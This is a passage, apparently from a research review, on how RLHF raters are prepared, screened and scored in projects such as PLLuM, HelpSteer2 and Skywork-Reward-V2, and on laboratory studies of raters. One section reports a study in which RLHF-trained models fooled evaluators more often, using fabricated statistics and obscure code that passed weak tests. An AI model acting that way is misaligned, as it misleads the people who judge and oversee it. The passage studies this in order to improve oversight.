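Some developers have published standards for model behavior, but these are not always instructions to raters. OpenAI released part of its guidelines for human reviewers in February 2023. In May 2024 it introduced its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidelines for raters. This doesn't establish what its raters use in 2026. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI doesn't mention in its documentation of GPT-5 how it used human feedback, if it used any. Alibaba named six criteria for labeling the data for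 Qwen 2.5: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. Anthropic's constitution for Claude guides a model that gives feedback in place of human raters.

Several projects that openly release their models or data still describe their raters in detail. Chalkidis considers it unclear how closely open datasets resemble the ones that large developers keep private. The open projects therefore show how a developer can prepare raters, but not whether the largest companies do the same.

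### Preparing raters for PLLuM

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models that six research institutions built with government funding. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project recruited, trained and supervised its raters, who started work in September 2024. About 40% were researchers and specialists from the six institutions, and a contractor, KODA.AI, supplied the rest.

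The project received 70 outside applications. Candidates scored model answers, corrected flawed ones, wrote better answers where the model's were inadequate, and gave short reasons for low scores and corrections. The researchers selected people whose scores matched the expert labels, who justified their scores clearly, and who knew the subject matter. Written reasons are useful in a screening test because a low score alone doesn't show whether the candidate noticed an invented source or just disliked the style.

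All raters, including the researchers' own colleagues, then completed a pilot round of 100 items that experts had labeled. The raters received individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases in groups. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue, so the pilot calibrated and screened raters, as OpenAI's training had in 2020. Kocoń and colleagues describe the pilot without stating how much agreement they required.

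Raters mostly ranked four answers to a prompt or scored single answers from 1 to 5. They ranked answers mainly by correctness and helpfulness, using safety, fairness, fluency, coherence and length only to separate answers that were otherwise similar. If all four answers were bad, the rater wrote a better one. The published description does not put correctness above helpfulness, so it would not tell raters how to rank the tenant's well-written letter that cites a made-up law.

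Only specially trained staff at one institution, NASK, saw prompts on controversial or harmful subjects. This protected the outside raters but meant that the two groups practiced on different kinds of answers.

Raters could skip an item if the prompt was contradictory, if it required specialist knowledge, or if a reasonable internet search could not confirm the answer, which implies that they were expected to search. The researchers capped skips at 40% of rankings but only 5% of single scores. A rater who could not verify 10% of the answers would have to score some of them anyway. The looser cap on rankings avoids such guesses, but the reward model then gets no comparisons from the items that raters found hardest to check.

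### What prompted a review

Senior reviewers, called super-annotators, spot-checked every batch. The first two columns of this table list the signals that prompted a review and how the reviewers responded. The third is an assessment of whether each signal would reveal a rater who has grown used to invented links.

| Signal | Reviewers' response | Would it expose the habituated rater? |
|---|---|---|
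| Inconsistent or unjustified scores | Give feedback or ask for an explanation | Only if the rater penalizes some invented links and not others |
| Many answers marked as impossible to score, for example because they are in the wrong language | Check the answers and reassign them if necessary | No |
| Different judgments on similar prompts | Look for a misunderstanding or a gap in the guidelines | Yes, if other raters still notice the links |
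| Unusually many skipped or discarded items | Check the difficulty of the items and the rater's workload | No, because the rater sees less to doubt |
| Difficult cases of bias, made-up information or current events | Consult the ethics lead or a language expert | Only if someone suspects that the information is made up |

The response to frequent skipping is sensible because raters may skip items that are hard, skip because they are tired, or skip because they are careful and refuse to guess. Reviewers also looked for evidence of fatigue, but Kocoń and colleagues don't say what counts as evidence.

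Most of these signals detect irregular behavior, but a habituated rater may behave very regularly. A rater who has just learned to spot invented sources could attract more attention, because they suddenly give low scores to the kind of answer they used to approve. Reviewers might then mistake an improvement for inconsistency. The spot checks could correct this, but only if the reviewers, who also read a lot of model text, still notice invented sources themselves.

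The project already had material for a more direct test. To get a wide range of answers, the researchers had instructed the models to make some of them misleading, biased, incoherent or too long. They could count how often each rater ranked a deliberately misleading answer first and check whether that rate changed over the weeks. Someone would first have to confirm that those answers were misleading, since a model instructed to mislead doesn't always succeed.

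The researchers also removed generic phrases from the answers before raters saw them. This kept raters from learning to recognize those phrases or growing used to them, but it also meant that training on the raters' choices would not teach the policy to avoid them.

Raters produced the fourth version of the dataset, dated October 22, 2024, in less than eight weeks, so any effect of several months' exposure could appear only in later work. This version contains 8,757 rankings and 10,242 scored answers.

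### From scores to preferences

Kocoń and colleagues converted each ranking of four answers into up to six preference pairs, or up to ten if the rater had added a fifth answer. For scored answers, they averaged each answer's scores on seven criteria and treated the answer with the higher average as preferred.

This average can favor the answer that the rater judged less accurate. Suppose two answers explain how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and one gives a false deadline. The rater notices the error and gives that answer 2 for correctness, but it is well written and gets 4 for helpfulness and length and 5 on the other four criteria, which averages 4.29. The accurate answer gets 5 for correctness, safety and fairness, 4 for helpfulness and language, and 3 for length and coherence, which averages 4.14. The reward model would learn to prefer the false answer.

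The two answers in a pair also went to different raters, so differences in strictness can determine which answer wins. If the better answer deserves 4.4 and the other 4.1, but the better one goes to someone who scores everything half a point lower, it gets 3.9 and loses. Such differences hardly affect side-by-side choices. The harm is limited because only 2,307 of the dataset's 57,374 pairs came from scores.

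For *HelpSteer2*, an open dataset of 21,362 model answers, NVIDIA had each rater score both answers to a prompt, one after the other, so that a strict rater would be strict with both (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Raters gave each answer 0 to 4 points for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness served as the overall quality rating. The complexity and verbosity scores described the answer rather than judging it, so a 4 for verbosity meant the answer was very long.

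An example in the guidelines shows why such scores need careful handling. The prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. One answer is just "No" and the other is a full sentence. The first six columns come from the guidelines, and the last two combine the scores in different ways.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Plain average | NVIDIA's weighted sum |
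|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.7 |

When the PLLuM researchers prepared HelpSteer2 for possible use, they counted an answer as preferred if it scored at least 3 for correctness and averaged more than 2.5. If they averaged all five scores, the perfect one-word answer would fail and the less helpful sentence would pass. NVIDIA's weights for one of its reward models subtract 0.4 for each point of verbosity, which puts the short answer first. But NVIDIA chose these weights because they worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, so they don't necessarily match how important each quality was to the raters.

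Under the guidelines, an answer with even minor made-up details can get at most 2 for correctness, and an answer that declines a request for lack of internet access should rank above one that makes up facts. Raters could also mark that they were unsure because they couldn't verify key information. This separates answers that a rater has checked from those that only look right, and developers could give the unchecked ones less weight in training.

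In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match), up from 0.85 in NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues conclude that length influenced raters less, and that facts mattered more because nearly all the newer answers were coherent. This is plausible, but the correctness scale also covers completeness, which overlaps with helpfulness, and a rater's general impression may have affected both scores. If a rater misses an error, both scores stay high, so scoring correctness separately doesn't guard against it.

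### Raising agreement by removing disagreement

HelpSteer2's raters agreed rather poorly at first, but their agreement improved. Their weighted κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness and from 0.472 to 0.793 for correctness. This version of κ counts a four-point difference 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

Some of this gain may reflect better instructions. The researchers and their vendor, Scale AI, clarified points such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But they also discarded about half of the scores. At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer, and the researchers kept only the three sets of scores that agreed best. The vendor removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers then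 dropped the roughly 10% of answers on which raters still disagreed too much.

Suppose an answer cites an invented study. Two raters believe it and give the answer 4 for helpfulness, while a third looks it up and gives 1. Two more raters join and give 4 and 3. The researchers keep the three scores that agree best, all 4s, and delete the only score from someone who checked. The remaining scores agree perfectly, but the label is wrong. A rater who often catches such errors could also be removed for disagreeing too much. The method works well against carelessness, but it cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who finds faults that others miss.

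HelpSteer2 also gives little evidence about the effects of long experience on raters. If the researchers kept half of the scores, about 1,000 raters produced roughly 128,000 sets of scores, or about 130 each. The average InstructGPT rater had probably read thousands of answers. Some of NVIDIA's raters may have done far more than 130, but most can't have had much time to learn a model's habits or grow used to them.

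NVIDIA's reward model results suggest that written guidelines are only part of what makes preference data useful. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model separately on four datasets and tested it on RewardBench. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with OpenAssistant (a crowdsourced collection of over 160,000 messages in 35 languages), 73.9% with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer dataset. HelpSteer2 took most of its guidelines and screening from the first HelpSteer, but it also had more raters per answer, heavier filtering, different prompts, and answers from better models. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

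NVIDIA later added direct preferences to the scores in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), and released human preferences across more tasks and languages in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

### Raters who can consult a model

The company Skywork AI had written rules for raters when it prepared the data for a family of reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters could use search engines and leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they checked code by having a model run it. They were not allowed to leave the judgment entirely to a model, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

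Before the rater started, models also classified each comparison by type of task, objectivity and how controversial it was, and wrote a short guideline for judging that pair. Human checkers rated a sample of these guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. Raters could edit the guidelines, but if a guideline doesn't mention sources, a rater who follows it may not think to check them.

To save time, models also marked many answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance. Raters still read the answers "in general", but their job was now partly to catch the model's wrong marks rather than to find errors themselves. This can be harder, because an answer with a false claim may already be marked correct.

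In an invented example, a model flags 80 of every 100 false answers, while raters working alone notice 60. If raters read just as carefully with the model's help, and their errors are independent of the model's, they miss only 8. If they accept every answer the model doesn't flag, they miss 20. That is half the 40 they would miss alone, but every rater who relies on that model misses the same 20, while raters working alone might miss different ones. Shared errors don't average out as random ones do, so the ratings can contain fewer mistakes overall and still be strongly biased toward answers with faults the model misses.

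Skywork's rules reduce this risk by requiring a search, which gives raters evidence from outside the model, and by letting them consult several models with different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that different models showed strong biases when labeling. But models may also make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from similar text. Developers could test for overreliance by occasionally showing raters a wrong verdict from a model and recording how often they overrule it.

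Liu and colleagues compared ways of labeling the pairs their raters had already checked. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the originals.

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without help from models | 81 | 76 |
| Models and people together | 87 | 77 |
| Models and people, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93 | 84 |

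The original raters could also use models, so this comparison favors methods that involve models and may not show that people and models judge better together than either does alone. When unaided people disagreed with an original label, they may have made a mistake that a model would have caught, or a model may have misled the original rater. To find out which happened more often, someone would have to check the disputed answers without relying on those models.

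The raters had time to become very experienced. Fewer than 20 people made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week in a project that lasted about nine months. If all of them stayed to the end, each judged at least 3,900 pairs on average. Some judgments took only 10 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read two long answers, although the difference may have been obvious or a model may already have checked them. If a rater's choices changed over those months, the reason would be hard to identify, because the models available for help probably changed too.

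Any blind spot in these judgments could also spread far beyond the pairs that people checked. Raters fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the training set contains 26 million. The researchers trained a reward model on the human-checked labels and used it, along with other models, to decide which labels in the larger pool to keep or reverse. When people reviewed samples of these decisions, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. This is good evidence that the filter introduced few errors that people could see. But if raters and their helper models had both accepted invented sources, the reward model would probably have accepted them too, and reviewers with the same blind spot would have approved the result.

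## What participants in laboratory studies are told

Participants in laboratory studies usually have a few hours to get used to their work, while Skywork's raters had about nine months. Many participants have never practiced judging the model outputs under test. If they approve wrong answers only because nobody prepared them, developers' raters may be much harder to mislead.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Participants judged outputs produced before and after this training, without knowing which were which.

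### Ten trial items

Participants did one of two tasks. In the reading task, they saw a long text, a question about it, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a given problem, and they could write test cases and run the program on them.

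The researchers hired 45 readers through Upwork, all native English speakers with experience in reading and answering questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. In a trial, each reader judged 10 arguments and gave a reason for every verdict. The researchers dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, who each judged 10 programs. They kept half, after removing people who cheated (for instance, by submitting explanations in the style of ChatGPT) or were very careless.

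These participants were better prepared than the word "naive" suggests. They had relevant skills, had practiced on ten items and had passed a check against known correct answers. Wen and colleagues also removed the readers who seemed easiest to mislead, which should have made the rest harder to fool. By contrast, OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters largely for agreement with its researchers, and Anthropic chose its select workers for their writing.

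Ten items is still very little practice. The paper does not report whether participants were told which of the ten they got wrong, so the trial screened them but may not have calibrated them. It also does not mention warning them about faults such as invented quotations.

The number of items per person is not in the paper either, but we can estimate it. Each experiment used 250 questions and two models, for 500 outputs. If one person judged each output, the programmers judged about 50 programs each, and the readers judged about 30 arguments each over two experiments. That would have taken a programmer about seven and a half hours and a reader about one and a half. These estimates total 126 of the 150 hours the researchers report for the whole study, so the true averages are probably not much higher.

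### More wrong answers approved

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before training | After training |
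|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but participants approved their wrong outputs far more often. In the reading task, participants also seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leniency alone would not explain the results there, because about half of the model's answers were right, and approving all answers more readily would have gained participants about as many correct verdicts as it lost them.

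The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two experiments and for 90% of the programmers, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. Participants also did not try less hard with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In a further test on 160 of the questions, the researchers rewarded models only for being correct. Wrong outputs from those models misled people much less often, so the problem seems to come from the imperfect reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

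The untrained reading model also made up evidence, some of it irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and a participant wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

Participants could check the argument against the source text, but they did not have time to read all of it. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Participants had three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant passage or trust the argument. A warning about fabricated quotations might have helped them decide what to search for, but more time might have helped them more.

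The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so participants relied more on their own tests, which were usually few and simple. One of its programs passed every test that a participant wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and was clear enough for people to find its error.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup made the models misleading. They examined the code and found that, during training, it cut each text to about 482 tokens before passing it to the reading model. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the text, so a model trained this way could hardly learn to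 answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full texts, a newer model and some other changes, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or another detail of the setup. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two experiments, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

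Wen and colleagues told their participants that they had been given limited information by design, because people who evaluate models under realistic conditions also have limited information. This is true of some raters, but OpenAI's summarization raters, for example, read the whole post before choosing a summary.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces models this misleading, and the effect would probably be smaller in a well-run pipeline. But it does not change the finding that screened participants approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, even with the source text in front of them. A reward model without access to the text is like a rater who never opens a link, so the study is most relevant to projects in which raters seldom check sources.

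### Confident wording and overused words

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave participants less preparation than Wen and colleagues did, but published their instructions in full. They recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. One group scored chatbot replies from 1 to 5. In about 210 words of instructions, the researchers asked these participants how happy they would be to receive each reply and left the criteria to them. They asked another group, in about 470 words, to look for seven kinds of error and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

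The researchers secretly told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative in some replies. They also checked 300 replies for errors themselves.

| Tone of the reply | Participants found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Participants reported errors in cautious replies more than half as often as the researchers did, but they reported errors in authoritative replies less than a tenth as often. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers based their figures on at most about 60 replies per tone and knew what they were testing for. Still, the 22-point gap for authoritative replies is too large to be sampling noise.

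The instruction to look facts up did not prevent this. Participants earned £0.60 for each pair of replies they checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical participant spent less than three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error. In an earlier part of the study, participants recognized a reply to the wrong prompt as the worse one more than 97% of the time, so they were not simply careless.

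Participants also marked these misplaced replies as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor general impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, more examples and trained raters could reduce this effect, but they did not test this.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave participants even less guidance. They asked whether human feedback could explain why models overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They compared Meta's Llama 3.2 before and after training on preferences and instructions, and listed the words that the later version used more. They then chose 30 pairs of model-written scientific abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the listed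 words and the other contained few.

Participants read a 36-word introduction to the task, which came with an example. In it, they were asked which text they "overall prefer" and told to do their best with hard choices. Each person judged 25 pairs, 20 of which tested the hypothesis. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time, a slight but statistically significant preference (p < 0.01).

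Training on even this slight a preference could visibly change a model's vocabulary. With the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example of a small shared bias, it would multiply the odds of the favored text by about 2.6.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, 158 of them for failing attention checks. They had recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia because developers often hire raters in such regions. The remaining participants may have resembled real raters in background, but they lacked the raters' practice. The researchers also left out words such as "delve", which had already provoked a backlash, so the result applies to words that participants had less reason to associate with AI.

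Newer studies give their participants similarly little practice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people each compared just 20 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The experiment was on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they are defending a choice they did not make. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes somewhat fuller preparation. Its participants worked for one to three hours, and the researchers warned them that the AI ratings they saw could be wrong. Some had also taken part in an earlier experiment.

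### How longer guidelines can create a shared bias

More detailed instructions might prevent these mistakes, but they also give every rater the same examples to learn from. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that paid workers had written to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one simple pattern, as did about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in much the same words, and 57–60% of the workers' questions did too.

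The researchers also tested the effect directly by asking NLP graduate students to write questions for two of these tasks, either with or without the original examples.

| Task | Questions following the main pattern, with examples | Without examples | Different patterns used, with examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last ("How long ...") | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| Whom or what a text refers to ("What is the name ...") | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

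Only ten people took part, so the percentages are imprecise. The participants also wrote questions, which leaves more room for imitation than choosing between two answers does.

Hosking and colleagues studied something closer to rating by having people who checked replies for a list of errors also give each reply an overall score. In almost every case, these scores followed the listed errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. The list changed what participants valued, or at least what they noticed.

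Comments on particular answers may have the same effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two chatbot replies that made the same four points about music. Three raters without help all chose reply A, as the original user had, though none felt sure. Three others all chose B after reading comments that praised its "thoughtful concluding paragraph" and called A's closing questions about a movie out of place. The case illustrates how one plausible comment could move several raters in the same direction, but the paper presents it as a selected case and warns that it does not prove an error, because nobody saw the earlier conversation.

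Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, examples in guidelines could especially influence raters who have no firm opinion on a question.

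In a hypothetical example, raters catch 30% of fake sources. The developer adds a page of examples, all fake web links. Raters now catch 80% of fake links but only 20% of fake books, because they concentrate on links. If both are equally common, raters catch 50% overall, and they probably agree with one another more often. But the reward model learns to penalize links much more than books, so the policy can earn a higher reward by citing fake books. Raters may also begin to reject genuine links.

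Some shared bias is deliberate, because guidelines are supposed to make raters apply the same standard. Guidelines cause harm when their examples cover only part of that standard and raters treat them as the whole. Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing examples from a large, varied pool and showing each person a different random selection. Doing this with raters would make them less likely to all overlook the same fault.

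### Preparation compared

The table compares the developers' projects with the three main laboratory studies. "Undisclosed" means the published descriptions do not give the information, and an asterisk marks an estimate.

| Project or study | Length of instructions | Warnings about model faults | Screening | Feedback | Contact with researchers | Items per person | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
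| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | A few lines | Added information | Vendor's benchmark questions | Undisclosed | Little | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Excerpt public, full length undisclosed | Inaccurate or added information | Speed and agreement during training | Researchers' choices and reasons | Chat, office hours, video calls | 1,800 comparisons* | Undisclosed |
| InstructGPT | One-page excerpt public, training version undisclosed | Made-up information | Four criteria | Undisclosed | Chat | 1,300 rankings* | Undisclosed |
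| Anthropic, 2022 | Short page and a longer one with examples | Invented links, statistics and other tells | Spot checks of writing | Group guidance, individual feedback undisclosed | Daily chat for select workers | 3,900 comparisons* (select workers) | Last phase five weeks, total undisclosed |
| Llama 2 | Undisclosed | Safety risks, none published on invented sources | Four tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 14 weekly batches |
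| PLLuM | Undisclosed | Rule for claims that raters cannot verify | Trial task and 100-item pilot | Individual error reports, group discussion | Senior reviewers, some raters were researchers | Undisclosed | Under eight weeks for one version |
| HelpSteer2 | Guidelines public, with examples | Made-up details limit the score | Removal for persistent disagreement | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 130 sets of scores* | Undisclosed |
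| Skywork | General rules and a short guideline for each pair | Facts need a search | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 3,900 pairs* | About nine months |
| Wen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Ten trial items, 45 of 65 people kept | Undisclosed | Researchers monitored the trial | 30 arguments or 50 programs* | 1.5 or 7.5 hours* |
| Hosking and colleagues | 210 words for scoring, 470 for errors | None for scoring, seven kinds for errors | Approval record, attention checks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Limit of 200 tasks | Undisclosed |
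| Juzek and Ward | 36-word introduction and an example | None in the introduction | Attention and speed checks, 213 of 400 people kept | Warning for working too fast | Undisclosed | 25 pairs | Undisclosed |

Developers' raters and laboratory participants differ most clearly in how much practice they get. Raters on several developers' projects judged thousands of items, while most laboratory participants judged a few dozen. HelpSteer2 is an exception, since its average rater judged only slightly more items than some laboratory participants did. Screening differs less, and the screening trial that Wen and colleagues used tested accuracy more directly than some developers' tests did.

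### Two ways the laboratory could mislead

Laboratory results may overstate how easily real raters are misled. Some developers show raters the researchers' choices and reasons, answer their questions, or tell them to look facts up. Many raters also have more than three minutes for a long text, or can skip an item they cannot judge. Wen and colleagues' participants assessed one output at a time, whereas a rater comparing two answers may notice a false claim because the other answer contradicts it. But preparation does not always work. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with dead links despite the warnings.

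The results may also understate the problem, because real raters evaluate a policy trained on their own judgments. In the hypothetical example, raters who had seen the guidelines caught 80% of invented links and 20% of invented books. Suppose each fault first appears in 10% of answers, so the raters catch half of all faults. Training on their choices then reduces invented links to 1% of answers but raises invented books to 15%. The same raters now catch only about 24% of faults, although they are still as good at spotting each kind.

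In most laboratory studies, the models don't learn from the participants' own judgments. Hosking and colleagues used existing models, and Wen and colleagues trained the models in their reading experiment on other people's judgments. Their programming experiment came closer, because they based the reward on the simple tests that their own participants tended to write in a pilot study. Wen and colleagues also paid participants more for correct verdicts and asked them only whether an output was correct. Real raters usually can't earn such a bonus, because there is no known answer to check their verdicts against, and they must weigh accuracy against helpfulness, safety and style.

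Laboratory studies probably overstate the danger from faults that guidelines describe and raters can check quickly. They probably understate the danger from faults that raters miss, because training encourages more of them.

To measure both effects, researchers could prepare one group of raters as a developer would, give another group only brief instructions, and train a separate policy on each group's choices. Each group would then judge both policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar first step, in which some participants learn a particular rule for judging and a control group does not. Participants in both groups judge behavior in a simple grid game, so the experiment would have to be adapted for text.

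## Whether experienced readers learn to recognize model text and its faults

If practice teaches people to recognize model text, raters who have read thousands of answers might notice faults that laboratory participants miss. The best evidence for this comes from readers who tried to distinguish articles by language models from articles by journalists.

### Editors who recognized almost every article

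Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave readers 300 English nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart from the same headline and subheading. Readers saw one article at a time, without its headline. They decided whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence and explained the decision in a paragraph.

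Five readers judged the first batch, in which the model articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Four did little better than guessing. They recognized 57% of the model articles on average, but also mistook about 52% of the journalists' articles for a model's, and they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited model-written text every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right. Frequent use alone did not explain the difference, because one of the other four also used several models daily, though not for writing.

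The researchers then recruited four more people who had experience editing model text. The majority vote of these five "experts" was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The researchers never told them which articles they had got wrong, so they must have already had most of the skill.

Individual experts were right about 79% to 96% of the time. If people with these error rates made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on one or two articles in 300, which is about what happened. The experts seem to have made few of the same mistakes, probably because they looked for different things. One noticed that models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and at least one of these names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. Another paid attention to whether quotations sounded like speech, and two noticed that models tend to list things in threes.

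Vocabulary was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of explanations, followed by sentence structure in 36%. Experts knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the other readers suspected any unusual word. Those readers also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the opposite was true, and they often took a neutral tone as a sign of AI.

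As a group, the experts still recognized model text when it was disguised. In one batch, GPT-4o had paraphrased the articles sentence by sentence, and the majority vote was right on all 60. For another batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to avoid everything in it. The majority was again right every time, but the experts were less confident.

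One expert recognized 28 of the 30 paraphrased articles, but only 5 of the 30 that o1-pro wrote without the guidebook and none of the 30 it wrote with the guidebook. The expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. A second expert still recognized most of these articles, but mistook 7 of the 30 human-written ones for a model's.

The same thing could happen to raters, because developers keep updating the policy while they collect comparisons. A rater may learn the patterns of one version and then miss the faults of the next. The expert who relied on informality could not find out that the clue had stopped working, because nobody revealed the answers.

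### Learning or selection

The four additional experts had to pass two tests. Ten candidates, all professional editors or writers who often used language models, first judged five difficult articles from the opening batch, each of which at most two of the original five readers had classified correctly. The five candidates who got at least four right went on to the rest of the batch, and four of them reached the required 90%.

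Luck does not plausibly explain the experts' success. Someone guessing would pass the five-article test 19% of the time, but would almost never get 54 of 60 right. The experts' scores on the first batch overstate their accuracy, because they were hired for those scores. But they judged the other 240 articles after qualifying, and their majority vote was wrong on one of them.

Six of the ten candidates failed even though they had much the same background as the successful ones. A few may have been unlucky, since a reader who is right 80% of the time would fail the first test about a quarter of the time. Still, the result suggests that editing model text does not reliably make someone an expert. People who notice small differences in wording may also be more likely to become editors. Russell and colleagues did not measure anyone's ability to recognize model text before they began working with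 it, so the study cannot separate what the experts learned from the ability they started with.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) raises a similar uncertainty about Amazon reviewers who accuse a book of being AI-written. Some may recognize model text because they know it well, while others may be guessing.

A developer that only wants good raters could hire people who pass such a test, however they gained their skill. To predict whether its existing raters will improve over several months, it needs evidence that the same people get better.

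### Attempts to teach the skill

Early attempts at brief training achieved little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether a person or a model had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Untrained workers were right about 57.9% of texts when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020. The researchers then tried three kinds of training on new groups of workers, using GPT-3 text.

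- Workers who read advice about which features were useful and which were misleading got 52% right.
- Workers who first judged three examples, and saw the answer and an explanation after each, got 55% right.
- Workers who compared three pairs of human and model texts, with the same explanations, got 53% right.

Only the training with three single examples produced a statistically significant improvement. Judging from the published rates, these workers recognized about 50% of the model texts, compared with 36% for untrained workers, and mistook 39% of human texts for model texts, compared with 35%. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the two kinds of text apart better, rather than from being more suspicious of all texts. But the workers also answered "definitely" about 14 percentage points more often, so their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

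The examples also changed what workers looked at. Among comments from untrained workers, 47% concerned form, such as grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Among comments from workers who had seen the examples, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content. A rater needs to make the same shift to notice a false claim in a fluent answer, although paying attention to content doesn't guarantee judging it correctly.

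Reading five texts gives little practice. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students played many rounds of a game. Each round began with a sentence written by a person. The player then saw more sentences one at a time and had to say when a model had taken over. Most of the model text came from GPT-2. Players identified the exact sentence where the model began 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

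Students in one section of a course got basic instructions and a fixed amount of credit for 30 minutes of play. Students in another section got a detailed guide to the errors models make, and credit that depended on their score. Both groups saw the correct answer after every round, but only the second group improved over time (a correlation of 0.42 between practice and score, compared with −0.06 in the first group).

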